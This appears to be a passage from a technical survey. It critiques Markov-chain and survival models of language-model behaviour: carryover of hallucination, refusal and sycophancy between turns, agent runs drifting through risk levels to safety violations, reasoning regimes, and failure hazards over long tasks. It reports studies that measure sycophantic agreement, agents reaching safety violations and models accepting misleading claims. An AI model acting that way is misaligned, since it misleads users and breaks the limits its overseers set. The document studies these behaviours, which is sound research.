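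A high diagonal entry in a transition matrix is, by itself, weak evidence that the next state depends on the current one. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries, the next reply was a hallucination 74% of the time after a hallucination and 62% of the time after a correct reply, so the previous label is associated with a difference of only 12 points.

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
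|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | – | – |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | – | – |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

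The first two columns average the three open models. Refusal persists most, with $\lambda$ close to 0.6. If a first-order chain were correct, a refusal would still raise the chance of another refusal by about 7 percentage points five turns later, and the effect of a hallucination would fall below 2 points after two turns. Simhi and colleagues left the closed models out of the refusal tests because their providers filter requests before they reach the model.

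Simhi and colleagues write that a chain with no carryover "satisfies the Markov property", and they treat a trace above 1 as a departure from it. This confuses the Markov property with independence. A trace above 1 rules out independence but not the Markov property, since a first-order Markov chain can have any trace between 0 and 2. A trace of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee the Markov property either, as the example of three-digit groups in the previous section shows.

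Their test of higher-order effects is the one that bears on the Markov property. They compare the frequency of a behaviour after $k$ turns in a row with it and after $k-1$ such turns with a turn without it just before them:

$$\Delta_k=P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k})-P(+\mid \underbrace{+,\dots,+}_{k-1},-),$$

with the most recent turn listed first. $\Delta_1$ is the same as $\lambda$. In a first-order chain, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ would be zero. The measured values were far smaller than $\Delta_1$ but still positive, so the labels have some memory beyond the latest turn.

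That memory could come from the model or from the order of the questions. Suppose the model refuses 90% of requests on some topics and 10% on others, regardless of its earlier replies. If half the conversations stay on a topic of the first kind and half on one of the second, the trace is 1.64 and $\Delta_2$ is 0.39 because of the questions alone.

Shuffling the questions lowered the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a change of topic weakens the influence of the conversation's history. But shuffling would also lower the trace in the example above, because neighbouring questions would no longer have similar chances of a refusal. The traces after shuffling are more informative. When neighbouring questions are unrelated, the traces of 1.12 and 1.06 for sycophancy are hard to attribute to the questions, so they probably reflect a modest influence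 of the earlier replies.

The best control holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues reduced each dataset to 200 questions so that the same question would recur in many conversations, then compared Llama's replies to it by the label of the previous turn. Persistence remained, at 3 to 20 points. For refusal it was 17 points on one dataset and 5 on the other, well below the three-model averages of 57 and 59 in the main experiment. Similarity between neighbouring questions probably accounts for much of the original figure, although Llama's own trace in that experiment may differ from the average. The conversations also differed in more than the previous label, so other text in the context may explain part of even these smaller effects.

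History does affect some replies. In conversations with similar neighbouring questions, Llama gave both kinds of reply to between 9% and 33% of the questions it received more than once, depending on the dataset. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

Simhi and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They measured the angle between a model's average internal activations when a behaviour is present and when it is absent. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, a wider angle went with a higher trace (rank correlation 0.78), and they describe the model as "geometrically trapped". A wide angle may make persistence possible, but their own shuffled conversations suggest that it doesn't produce it. For refusals by Llama on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67 degrees with similar questions and 69 degrees with shuffled ones, while the average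 trace on that dataset fell from 1.57 to 1.09.

### Risk levels in agent runs

Dhodapkar and Pishori come closer to agent drift, because their labels describe runs with tools. An agent built on Claude Sonnet produced 357 short runs, which ranged from 2 to 25 steps, averaged 8.3, and totaled 2,947. The fitted probabilities of moving among the five risk labels are as follows.

| Now | SAFE next | MILD next | ELEVATED next | CRITICAL next | VIOLATED next |
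|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| MILD | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| ELEVATED | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| CRITICAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| VIOLATED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike He and colleagues, they tested the order of the chain. A chi-squared test rejected the first-order model ($p<0.001$). A first-order chain predicted the next label correctly 75.3% of the time, a second-order chain 81.6% and a third-order chain 83.6%.

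This improvement, which Dhodapkar and Pishori call modest, looks larger when compared with what the first-order chain does. In every row of the table, the most likely next label is the present one, so the first-order chain always predicts "no change", and its accuracy is the share of steps at which the label stayed the same. The second-order chain removes about a quarter of the errors and the third-order chain about a third. Both can do this only by correctly predicting some of the changes, which are what matter for drift.

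The extra memory may come from the merged states behind each label, from the pooling of different tasks, or from both.

Accuracy also depends on how the labels are defined. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from the state, next-label accuracy on their test set rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. The remaining labels were easier to predict but carried less information about risk. Next-label accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between label sets, though it is a fair way to compare Markov orders on the same set.

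### Certain violation in a chain with no finish

The most striking claim in the paper is that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. It comes from the standard mathematics of absorbing chains. One separates the states that the chain can leave from the absorbing ones, and writes the transition matrix as

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}Q & R\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $Q$ has the probabilities of moving among the non-absorbing states and $R$ those of moving from them into an absorbing state. The probability of being in state $j$ after $n$ steps, starting from $i$ and without absorption, is the corresponding entry of $Q^n$. Adding these over all $n$ gives the expected number of visits to each state, which is called the fundamental matrix:

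$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

The row sums of $N$ are the expected numbers of steps before absorption, and the entries of $B=NR$ are the probabilities of ending in each absorbing state.

For the matrix above, an agent that starts in SAFE spends an average of 2.2 steps there, 2.7 in MILD, 3.4 in ELEVATED and 5.9 in CRITICAL, for a total of 14.2 steps before it reaches VIOLATED. Because VIOLATED is the only absorbing state and the agent can reach it from every other label, each entry of $B$ is 1.

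In the data, 186 of the 357 runs (52%) ended in a violation. The chain has no state for the other 171, which ended without one. Its transition probabilities describe only steps after which the run continued, so it treats an agent that has finished its task as still working. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the certainty of a violation to the fact that two of their risk measures can never decrease. That alone would not make a violation certain, since an agent could remain CRITICAL until it finished.

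Adding a second absorbing state, FINISHED, lowers the probability that an agent starting in SAFE ever reaches VIOLATED. If, for illustration, the agent finishes with probability 0.1 at each step before a violation and otherwise follows the table, that probability drops from 100% to 37%. With a realistic model of when runs end, the figure would depend on the type of task. Only 4 of 90 system administration runs had violations, but a chain fitted to those runs without a finishing state would give a probability of 100%, provided that every label had some route to VIOLATED.

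Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents complete their tasks and stop, and they recommend looking at the probability of a violation within the expected length of a task, which is a sensible use of the chain. Their claim that a violation is eventually certain follows from the states they chose and is almost no evidence about agents.

### Hidden regimes in a model's reasoning

The last group of studies models internal activity instead of visible behaviour. Harrasse and colleagues recorded a model's activations at the last word of each sentence while it reasoned through a problem in writing. They compressed each activation into a short list of numbers, $z_t$, and fitted a switching model. At sentence $t$ the model is in one of $K$ hidden regimes, $s_t$, and

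$$\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=T_{ij},\qquad z_{t+1}=A_{s_t}z_t+b_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t .$$

Each regime has its own linear rule ($A$ and $b$) for the next activation and its own amount of noise, $\varepsilon_t$. The regimes form a Markov chain by assumption, and so does the pair $(s_t,z_t)$. The activations alone need not form one, because earlier activations can help identify the current regime.

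The regimes are hidden, so the fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each regime at each sentence. It then uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the linear rules and the transition matrix. After 50 rounds, it assigns each sentence its most probable regime.

The main comparison paired four ordinary language models with versions trained to reason, on four sets of mathematics and knowledge problems. On arithmetic problems that both versions of a 14-billion-parameter model solved, the reasoning version stayed in one regime for 8.7 sentences on average and the ordinary version for 2.9. Averaged over all the problem sets, however, the probability of staying in the same regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for the Llama pair but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter pair. The more consistent change was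 that transitions became less uniform in the reasoning versions.

On two of the problem sets, the switching model explained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the variance in the next activation than a single linear rule did. This advantage depended on the order of the sentences. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each trace, the switching model did worse than the linear rule in every case. If the regimes come from the full trace, the gains measure fit rather than forecasting ability, because the next activation helps determine the regime used to predict it.

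To test whether the regimes form a Markov chain, they applied the two-step check and used BIC to compare first- and second-order chains. Sequences from reasoning models satisfied the two-step equation better than shuffled sequences did, and the first-order chain had the better BIC in the large majority of runs. The ordinary models gave less consistent results on the two-step check.

### Does the decoder favour a Markov verdict?

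These tests examine labels that a Markov model helped to choose. The procedure, called forward–backward decoding, computes the probability of regime $k$ at sentence $t$ from the whole trace:

$$\mathbb{P}(s_t=k\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;\alpha_t(k)\,\beta_t(k).$$

The factor $\alpha_t(k)$ covers the trace up to sentence $t$, and $\beta_t(k)$ covers what follows. Both use the first-order matrix $T$, which can determine the label when an activation is ambiguous.

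Suppose the previous sentence was certainly in regime A, and the fitted chain stays in A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. The new activation is twice as likely under B as under A. Ignoring later sentences, the probability of A is

$$\frac{0.9\times1}{0.9\times1+0.1\times2}=0.82,$$

so the decoder labels the sentence A. It would choose B only if the activation were more than nine times as likely under B. If the true regimes depended on the last two states, decoding of this kind could replace some of that dependence with first-order transitions, and the test would then miss it.

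Decoding can also bias the result against the Markov property, because it tends to remove visits to a regime that last only one sentence. A regime that has just begun is then less likely to end at the next sentence than one that has lasted longer, which is a form of second-order memory. The method therefore doesn't guarantee a Markov result, but such a result isn't independent evidence that the regimes are Markov. Its reliability depends on how clearly the activations separate the regimes.

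BIC also favors simple chains. With five regimes, a second-order chain has 80 more free parameters than a first-order one. With 1,000 transitions, BIC would choose the second-order chain only if the extra memory raised the log-likelihood by more than 0.28 nats per step. With 10,000 transitions, the threshold would be about 0.04. In the earlier example with error rates of 5% and 30%, the gain was 0.044 nats.

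Harrasse and colleagues ran several controls, but these address other concerns. They retrained the compression step without encouraging it to place neighbouring sentences close together, and the reasoning models still had more persistent regimes than the ordinary ones in all 12 comparisons. They also removed a prior on the transition matrix $T$, with almost no effect. Removing it changes the estimate of $T$, but the decoder still uses $T$ to assign regimes.

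A simulation could show how much the decoder matters. It would generate activations from regimes with known second-order memory and realistic noise, fit the first-order switching model, decode the regimes and count how often BIC detects the memory. If BIC usually detected it, the preference for first-order chains in the real data would be much stronger evidence against second-order memory.

An intervention gives separate evidence that the regimes matter. Harrasse and colleagues pushed the activations of ordinary models towards transitions typical of their reasoning versions, using only problems that the ordinary model had failed in all eight attempts. With the intervention, the models solved between 22% and 60% of these problems within eight attempts. These figures may overstate the effect, because the 0% baseline comes from selecting failures, and eight new attempts without the intervention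 might also have solved some of the problems. The result also does not show that the regimes are Markov, since they could influence reasoning either way. Harrasse and colleagues do not extend their claims to tool use or long agent tasks.

### A similar model with a different compression

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a closely related model to eight language models. They used four regimes and kept the 40 directions in which activations vary most, which cover about half the total variance. On traces not used for fitting, their model explained 68% of the variance in the next activation, compared with 51% for a single linear rule.

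They also tested simpler versions on another held-out set, where the full model explained 74%. A version with only one regime explained 58%, and a version with four regimes but a constant push in each, regardless of the present activation, explained 35%. In a martingale every push is zero, but the improvement from 35% to 74% means that the present activation helps to predict the next change. Activations measured this way therefore drift predictably from one sentence to the next.

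The data are less suited to studying memory. Carson and Reisizadeh had about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 traces, roughly four per trace, and removed transitions in which the activation moved very little. Traces this short contain little information about whether a regime depends on events ten or twenty sentences earlier. Unlike Harrasse and colleagues, they report no comparison of first- and second-order regimes.

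The fitted dynamics did not transfer well between language models, which suggests that the regimes are largely specific to each model. A version fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems explained 73% of the variance for that model and task, 65% when only the task changed, and 48% when only the model changed, to Mistral-7B.

Carson and Reisizadeh also inserted misleading prompts into about 3,000 longer traces, each around 50 sentences long. A three-regime version predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the false claim, compared with 55% for a linear model. The misleading prompts made a move into the misinformation regime much more likely, so the transition probabilities depended on what the model had just read. A single constant matrix can only average over such inputs. An agent receives new input with every tool result, so a regime model of a long session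 would need transition probabilities that vary with that input.

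## Whether an agent's risk of failure depends on how long it has run

Most of the chains fitted in the last section have constant transition probabilities. If such a chain has only two states, "running" and "failed", and failure is absorbing, the hazard is the same at step 500 as at step 5. Several researchers have asked whether real agents behave this way, but most of their evidence comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and very little from following an agent through a run.

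Failure can be recorded with a label that is 0 until the agent fails and 1 afterwards. Until the agent fails, the label's predictable drift equals the hazard. Researchers disagree about whether the hazard changes as the run gets longer.

### Constant hazard and the half-life

If an agent fails at each step with probability $h$, whatever has happened so far, it survives $n$ steps with probability $(1-h)^n$. In continuous time, let $S(t)$ be the probability of no failure by time $t$. The hazard is the rate at which surviving runs fail:

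$$\lambda(t)=-\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}=-\frac{d}{dt}\ln S(t).$$

If $\lambda$ is constant, $\ln S$ falls linearly from zero, so $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$. Half of all runs survive to $T_{50}=\ln 2/\lambda$, and half of those survive another $T_{50}$, as with radioactive atoms.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's success rate has a half-life, measured by how long tasks take a person. The data came from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and records how often AI agents complete the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. If the hazard per human minute is constant, this horizon is a half-life.

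The reasoning behind the proposal is that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which must succeed. If each minute of work, measured by how long a human would take, carries the same independent chance of failure, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that succeeds on half of one-day tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks.

The model also fixes the ratios between horizons. Solving $e^{-\lambda t}=p$ gives $T_p=-\ln p/\lambda$, so

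$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}=0.322 .$$

Under the exponential model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because the chance of surviving three periods with an 80% chance of survival each is $0.8^3$, or about one half. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while the exponential model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord thought this difference was within the noise. He also judged that exponential curves, which have one parameter fewer, fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curves, but he made no formal comparison.

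People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. About half of their attempts succeeded on 1.5-hour tasks, and more than 20% succeeded on 12-hour tasks, for which a constant hazard predicts $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles, but a constant hazard squares the rate.) One explanation Ord offers is that the human data pool people of different ability. Ord adds in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could have the same effect on the curves for agents.

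### Human minutes and agent steps

The time in this model is how long a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that this is usually the geometric mean of the times of engineers who completed the task, though for 29% of tasks it is an expert's value. The method ignores how long the AI takes, so a one-hour task might take one agent 20 steps and another 200. Each task has one length, and METR scores only how the attempt ends. A horizon curve therefore compares different tasks and doesn't follow an agent over the course of a run.

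The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between 2 and 30 human minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. The 30-minute tasks in this collection probably just aren't much harder for AI than the 2-minute ones. Reading the curve literally as a hazard would instead imply that an agent runs almost no risk of failure between the second and thirtieth minute of a task.

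Counting agent steps avoids this problem. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, varying the number of steps. A constant hazard per step produces a geometric curve, which fit the results better than a threshold or a straight line in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

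Mittal interprets this fall in accuracy as a rising hazard, but the accuracy figures include steps after the first error. Accuracy would fall in the same way if the hazard were constant and the agent did worse after making a mistake, because more of its later steps come after a mistake. Measuring the hazard requires excluding all steps after the first error.

On the one task where agents chose their own tool calls, a constant hazard fits some models' results badly. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen. With a constant hazard, 87% success at eight steps would imply 76% at sixteen.

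*Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes a similar comparison using 23,392 runs of ten models and reports that success decays faster than a constant hazard predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but the observed rate was 22.2%. However, the average success rate over all ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where a constant hazard gives 34% ($0.763^4$).

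### Weibull curves and an apparent decline

The simplest curve that lets the hazard change is the Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\kappa}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa-1}.$$

The scale $s$ stretches the curve in time, and the shape $\kappa$ determines whether the hazard falls with time ($\kappa<1$), stays constant ($\kappa=1$) or rises ($\kappa>1$). For example, at $\kappa=0.6$, each doubling of $t$ lowers the hazard by about a quarter.

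Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in January 2026. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports, the shape was near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. These shapes imply very different success rates away from the 50% horizon:

| Shape $\kappa$ | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
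|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1/69 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 20% |
| 0.37 | 0.05 | 1/93,000 | 31% |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape does better on long tasks and worse on short ones.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because the fitted Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve's better fit alone would not have been enough, since it includes the exponential as a special case and can never fit worse.

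Ord also noted that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and that the two give very different estimates at high reliability. The 99% horizon is about 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

### A Markov chain can have a changing hazard

A hazard that really did change during a task would still not refute a Markov model. It would refute only the chain in which every surviving run is in the same state, with a fixed chance of failure. With $Q$ for the transitions among the non-absorbing states, as before, $\alpha$ for the starting probabilities as a row vector and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the chance of surviving $n$ steps is

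$$S(n)=\alpha\,Q^{n}\,\mathbf 1 .$$

One hypothetical agent starts out sound, becomes confused with probability 0.1 per step and never recovers. It can fail only when confused, with probability 0.2 per step. A second hypothetical agent starts by exploring an unfamiliar project. At each exploring step, it fails with probability 0.1 and settles into routine work with probability 0.3. During routine work, it fails with probability 0.01 per step.

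| Steps survived | Hazard, agent that gets confused | Hazard, agent that settles in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Both chains have fixed transition matrices. The hazard changes because the mix of states among the surviving runs changes, and it levels off once the mix stabilizes. The label "running" groups these states together, so the number of steps a run has survived helps to predict failure, as it did in the pool of easy and hard tasks.

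### What one curve leaves undetermined

Zhao proves that we usually can't tell from a horizon curve whether the hazard changes within a task at all. As the earlier example showed, pooling easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard appear to fall. Zhao works out how large this effect can be for the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted.

METR's log-logistic curve is $S(t)=1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Its 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times its 50% horizon, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of about a quarter corresponds to $\beta$ close to 1. Now suppose that every task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ varies among tasks with probability density $he^{-h\lambda}$. The average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

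$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is exactly the log-logistic curve with $\beta=1$. The pooled hazard is $1/(h+t)$, so it halves between $t=0$ and $t=h$, even though no task has a falling hazard.

The general result uses a model in which a task of human length $t$ has success probability

$$p=e^{-Z\,(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $Z$ is the task's difficulty, which survival analysts call frailty, and $k$ is the shape of the hazard within a task. The distribution of $Z$ may take any form, but it must be the same for tasks of every length. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with steepness $\beta$ can arise from a within-task shape $k$ if and only if $k\ge\beta$. Likewise, a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can arise from any $k\ge\kappa$.

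A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task ($k=0.6$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k=3$). More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would not narrow this range. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, below the range Hamilton found for leading models. These results remove the support for Ord's second conclusion but do not restore the first.

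### Comparing two runs of the same task

Repeated runs add the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, both succeed with probability $p^2$. Averaging over tasks of length $t$ gives

$$m_2(t)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}\right]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}\right]=S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right).$$

The chance that both runs succeed at length $t$ equals the chance that one run succeeds at length $2^{1/k}t$. On a base-2 logarithmic time axis, the curve for pairs is the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$.

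Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a log-logistic curve with $\beta=0.8$. Three different within-task shapes give this same curve, but they disagree about pairs of runs on 60-minute tasks:

| Within-task shape $k$ | Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed at 60 minutes | Length at which one run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 33% | 143 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 36% | 120 minutes |
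| 2 | Rises | 43% | 85 minutes |

How often two runs of the same task agree shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. For an agent that succeeds in half its runs on 60-minute tasks, both runs would succeed 25% of the time if the tasks were equally hard, and 50% of the time if it always solved half of them and never solved the others. Large differences among tasks make the pooled hazard fall over time, so if it falls less than these differences alone would cause, the hazard within each task must be rising.

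Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. They would expect about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI system and how long the task takes a human.

### The first steps of a long task

Interpreting $k$ as a change during a task also requires that the task's first steps be as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

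Suppose an agent completes 80% of 10-step tasks and 50% of 20-step tasks, all equally difficult. Under the prefix assumption, 80% of the 20-step runs are still correct at step 10, and $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%, of those survive the second half. The hazard therefore rises, from a 20% failure rate in the first half to 37.5% in the second. But longer tasks may instead be harder from the start, and the agent may have about a 71% chance of completing each half of a 20-step task. The hazard would then be constant within the task, and the final success rates would be the same.

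Zhao shows that this ambiguity is general. If an agent's success rate on each task would fall as the task got longer, one can always fit a single survival curve to the final results, whatever happened in the early steps. No statistical method that uses only final outcomes can then detect whether the curve matches those steps. Final outcomes can refute the assumption of a single curve only in special cases, such as when the agent succeeds more often on longer tasks. A proper test has to record whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, ideally for the same task at two lengths.

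### Four preregistered experiments

Zhao built arithmetic tasks for this test. The prompt gives a starting number $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and the model calculates $x_k=a_kx_{k-1}+b_k$ step by step. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task use the same numbers as the 24-step version. Each experiment used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length. Zhao fixed the designs and main analyses in advance in dated documents, but did not file them with an outside registry.

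The table gives the share of short-version runs that completed the common steps correctly, minus the same share for long-version runs.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, temperature 1 | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
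| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption failed in every comparison. In the replication with recommended settings, lengthening the task had almost no effect on the first six steps, but on steps 19 to 24, the failure rate among runs that had been correct until then was 1.8% in the 24-step task and 13.4% in the 48-step one.

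A longer task also has longer lists in its prompt, so the decomposition experiment measured the effects of list length and request length separately. Lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 values from lists that were already long lowered it by a further 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the total, −3.3 points, comes from an extra sentence telling the model where to stop. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the longer request by 11.4. At length 96, 69 of that model's 800 runs gave no readable answer and counted as failures, but even if all of them had been correct on the common steps, the total difference would be at least 22.8 points.

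The same data allow a test within a single run, without a prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant, a task's chance of surviving 48 steps is the square of its chance of surviving 24, and if the hazard falls, it is higher. Zhao averaged the difference $P(48)-P(24)^2$ over tasks and found −0.50 in the pilot and between −0.53 and −0.63 in the later Qwen3-8B experiments. The corresponding average for gpt-oss-20b, at steps 48 and 96, was −0.13. At least some tasks therefore accumulated risk faster in the second half of the run, but the average doesn't show that most did, or that the hazard rose at every step.

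When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate fell back to that of a short task. The new task had shorter lists, and the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in its context, so either change could explain the lower failure rate.

Estimates based only on final outcomes exaggerated the rise in failure risk. In the replication with recommended settings, one estimation method gave $k=7.45$ from the final results of tasks with 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps, but $k=4.20$ from the steps within the 48-step runs. The size of this gap is unreliable because the method tended to overestimate $k$ in some simulated checks. However, a higher estimate from final results is what one would expect if long tasks are harder from early on.

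These tasks involve no tools, files or user messages, and both models are small. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but whether it fails on METR's software tasks is still unknown.

### METR's repeated runs

Zhao also applied the shift formula to two public releases of METR's run records, which cover 170 and 228 tasks and share 155. The formula estimates $1/k$, and a value below 1 means a rising hazard if all the assumptions hold. The table counts the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose 95% interval for $1/k$ is entirely below 1.

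| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with times measured on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5, $1/k$ was 0.27 in the older release (interval 0.12 to 0.48) and 0.46 in the newer one (0.27 to 0.76), so the shape $k$ was about 3.7 and 2.2, respectively. In the main analyses, no model's interval was entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a declining hazard. Zhao points out that this doesn't rule out a decline.

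The estimates depend on several conditions:

1. Runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is given. A fault in shared infrastructure could make runs fail together, which would look like a larger difference among tasks and so like a rising hazard. Pairs from different batches reduce this risk but don't remove it.
2. The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
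3. The horizon curve is log-logistic. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes counts against this.
4. The choice of which tasks to repeat or exclude doesn't distort the sample.
5. The prefix assumption holds.

The last assumption, that difficulty for the agent grows in proportion to human time, is the most doubtful, because the arithmetic experiments violated it in a way that makes $k$ look too large. If it doesn't hold, a value of $k$ above 1 may mean only that difficulty grows more than proportionally. METR's data therefore don't establish whether the hazard within a task is constant, falling or rising.

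### Leaving early in a waiting game

Observing agents at every step avoids having to compare different tasks. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) recorded 84,540 runs of a game based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 simulated minutes, the agent answers "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ends the game with one marshmallow, and waiting to the end earns two.

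The study used eight models, each under 64 combinations of conditions. Agents played alone or saw what others did. Their instructions could assign them an age (child, adult or senior), say how much they liked marshmallows, and require them to question themselves before answering. The event is the first decision to eat. Runs that reach minute 20 without one are censored, meaning that they count as survivors up to that point, with no assumption about what would happen later.

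Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. (The paper reports 17.6%, which is probably an average over conditions.) By the paper's averages, 6.2% ate at the first opportunity. Among the rest, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. The survival curves had three broad forms. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also had an early spike, followed by a second rise in minutes 14 to 19.

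To separate time from the conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i\beta,$$

where $h_i(t)$ is run $i$'s hazard at minute $t$, $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each minute and $X_i$ records the model and the conditions. The odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to be a child as for one told to be an adult. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference. When the researchers removed the persona instructions, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. Much of the falling hazard in the pooled data therefore comes from heterogeneity among the personas.

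The late rise in two of the models isn't clear evidence of memory either. Every prompt includes the number of minutes that have passed, so an agent that read only the latest prompt could still behave differently at minute 17. If the state includes the minute as well as "still waiting", a Markov chain can reproduce any of the three hazard shapes.

Eating early is also an odd kind of failure, because the rules allow it and an agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows may be following its instructions when it eats. The event measures a choice of the smaller reward under a given prompt, not factual errors, faulty tool use or the effect of thousands of steps of accumulated context. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to a model's loss of consistency under adversarial questioning, which is closer to a malfunction.

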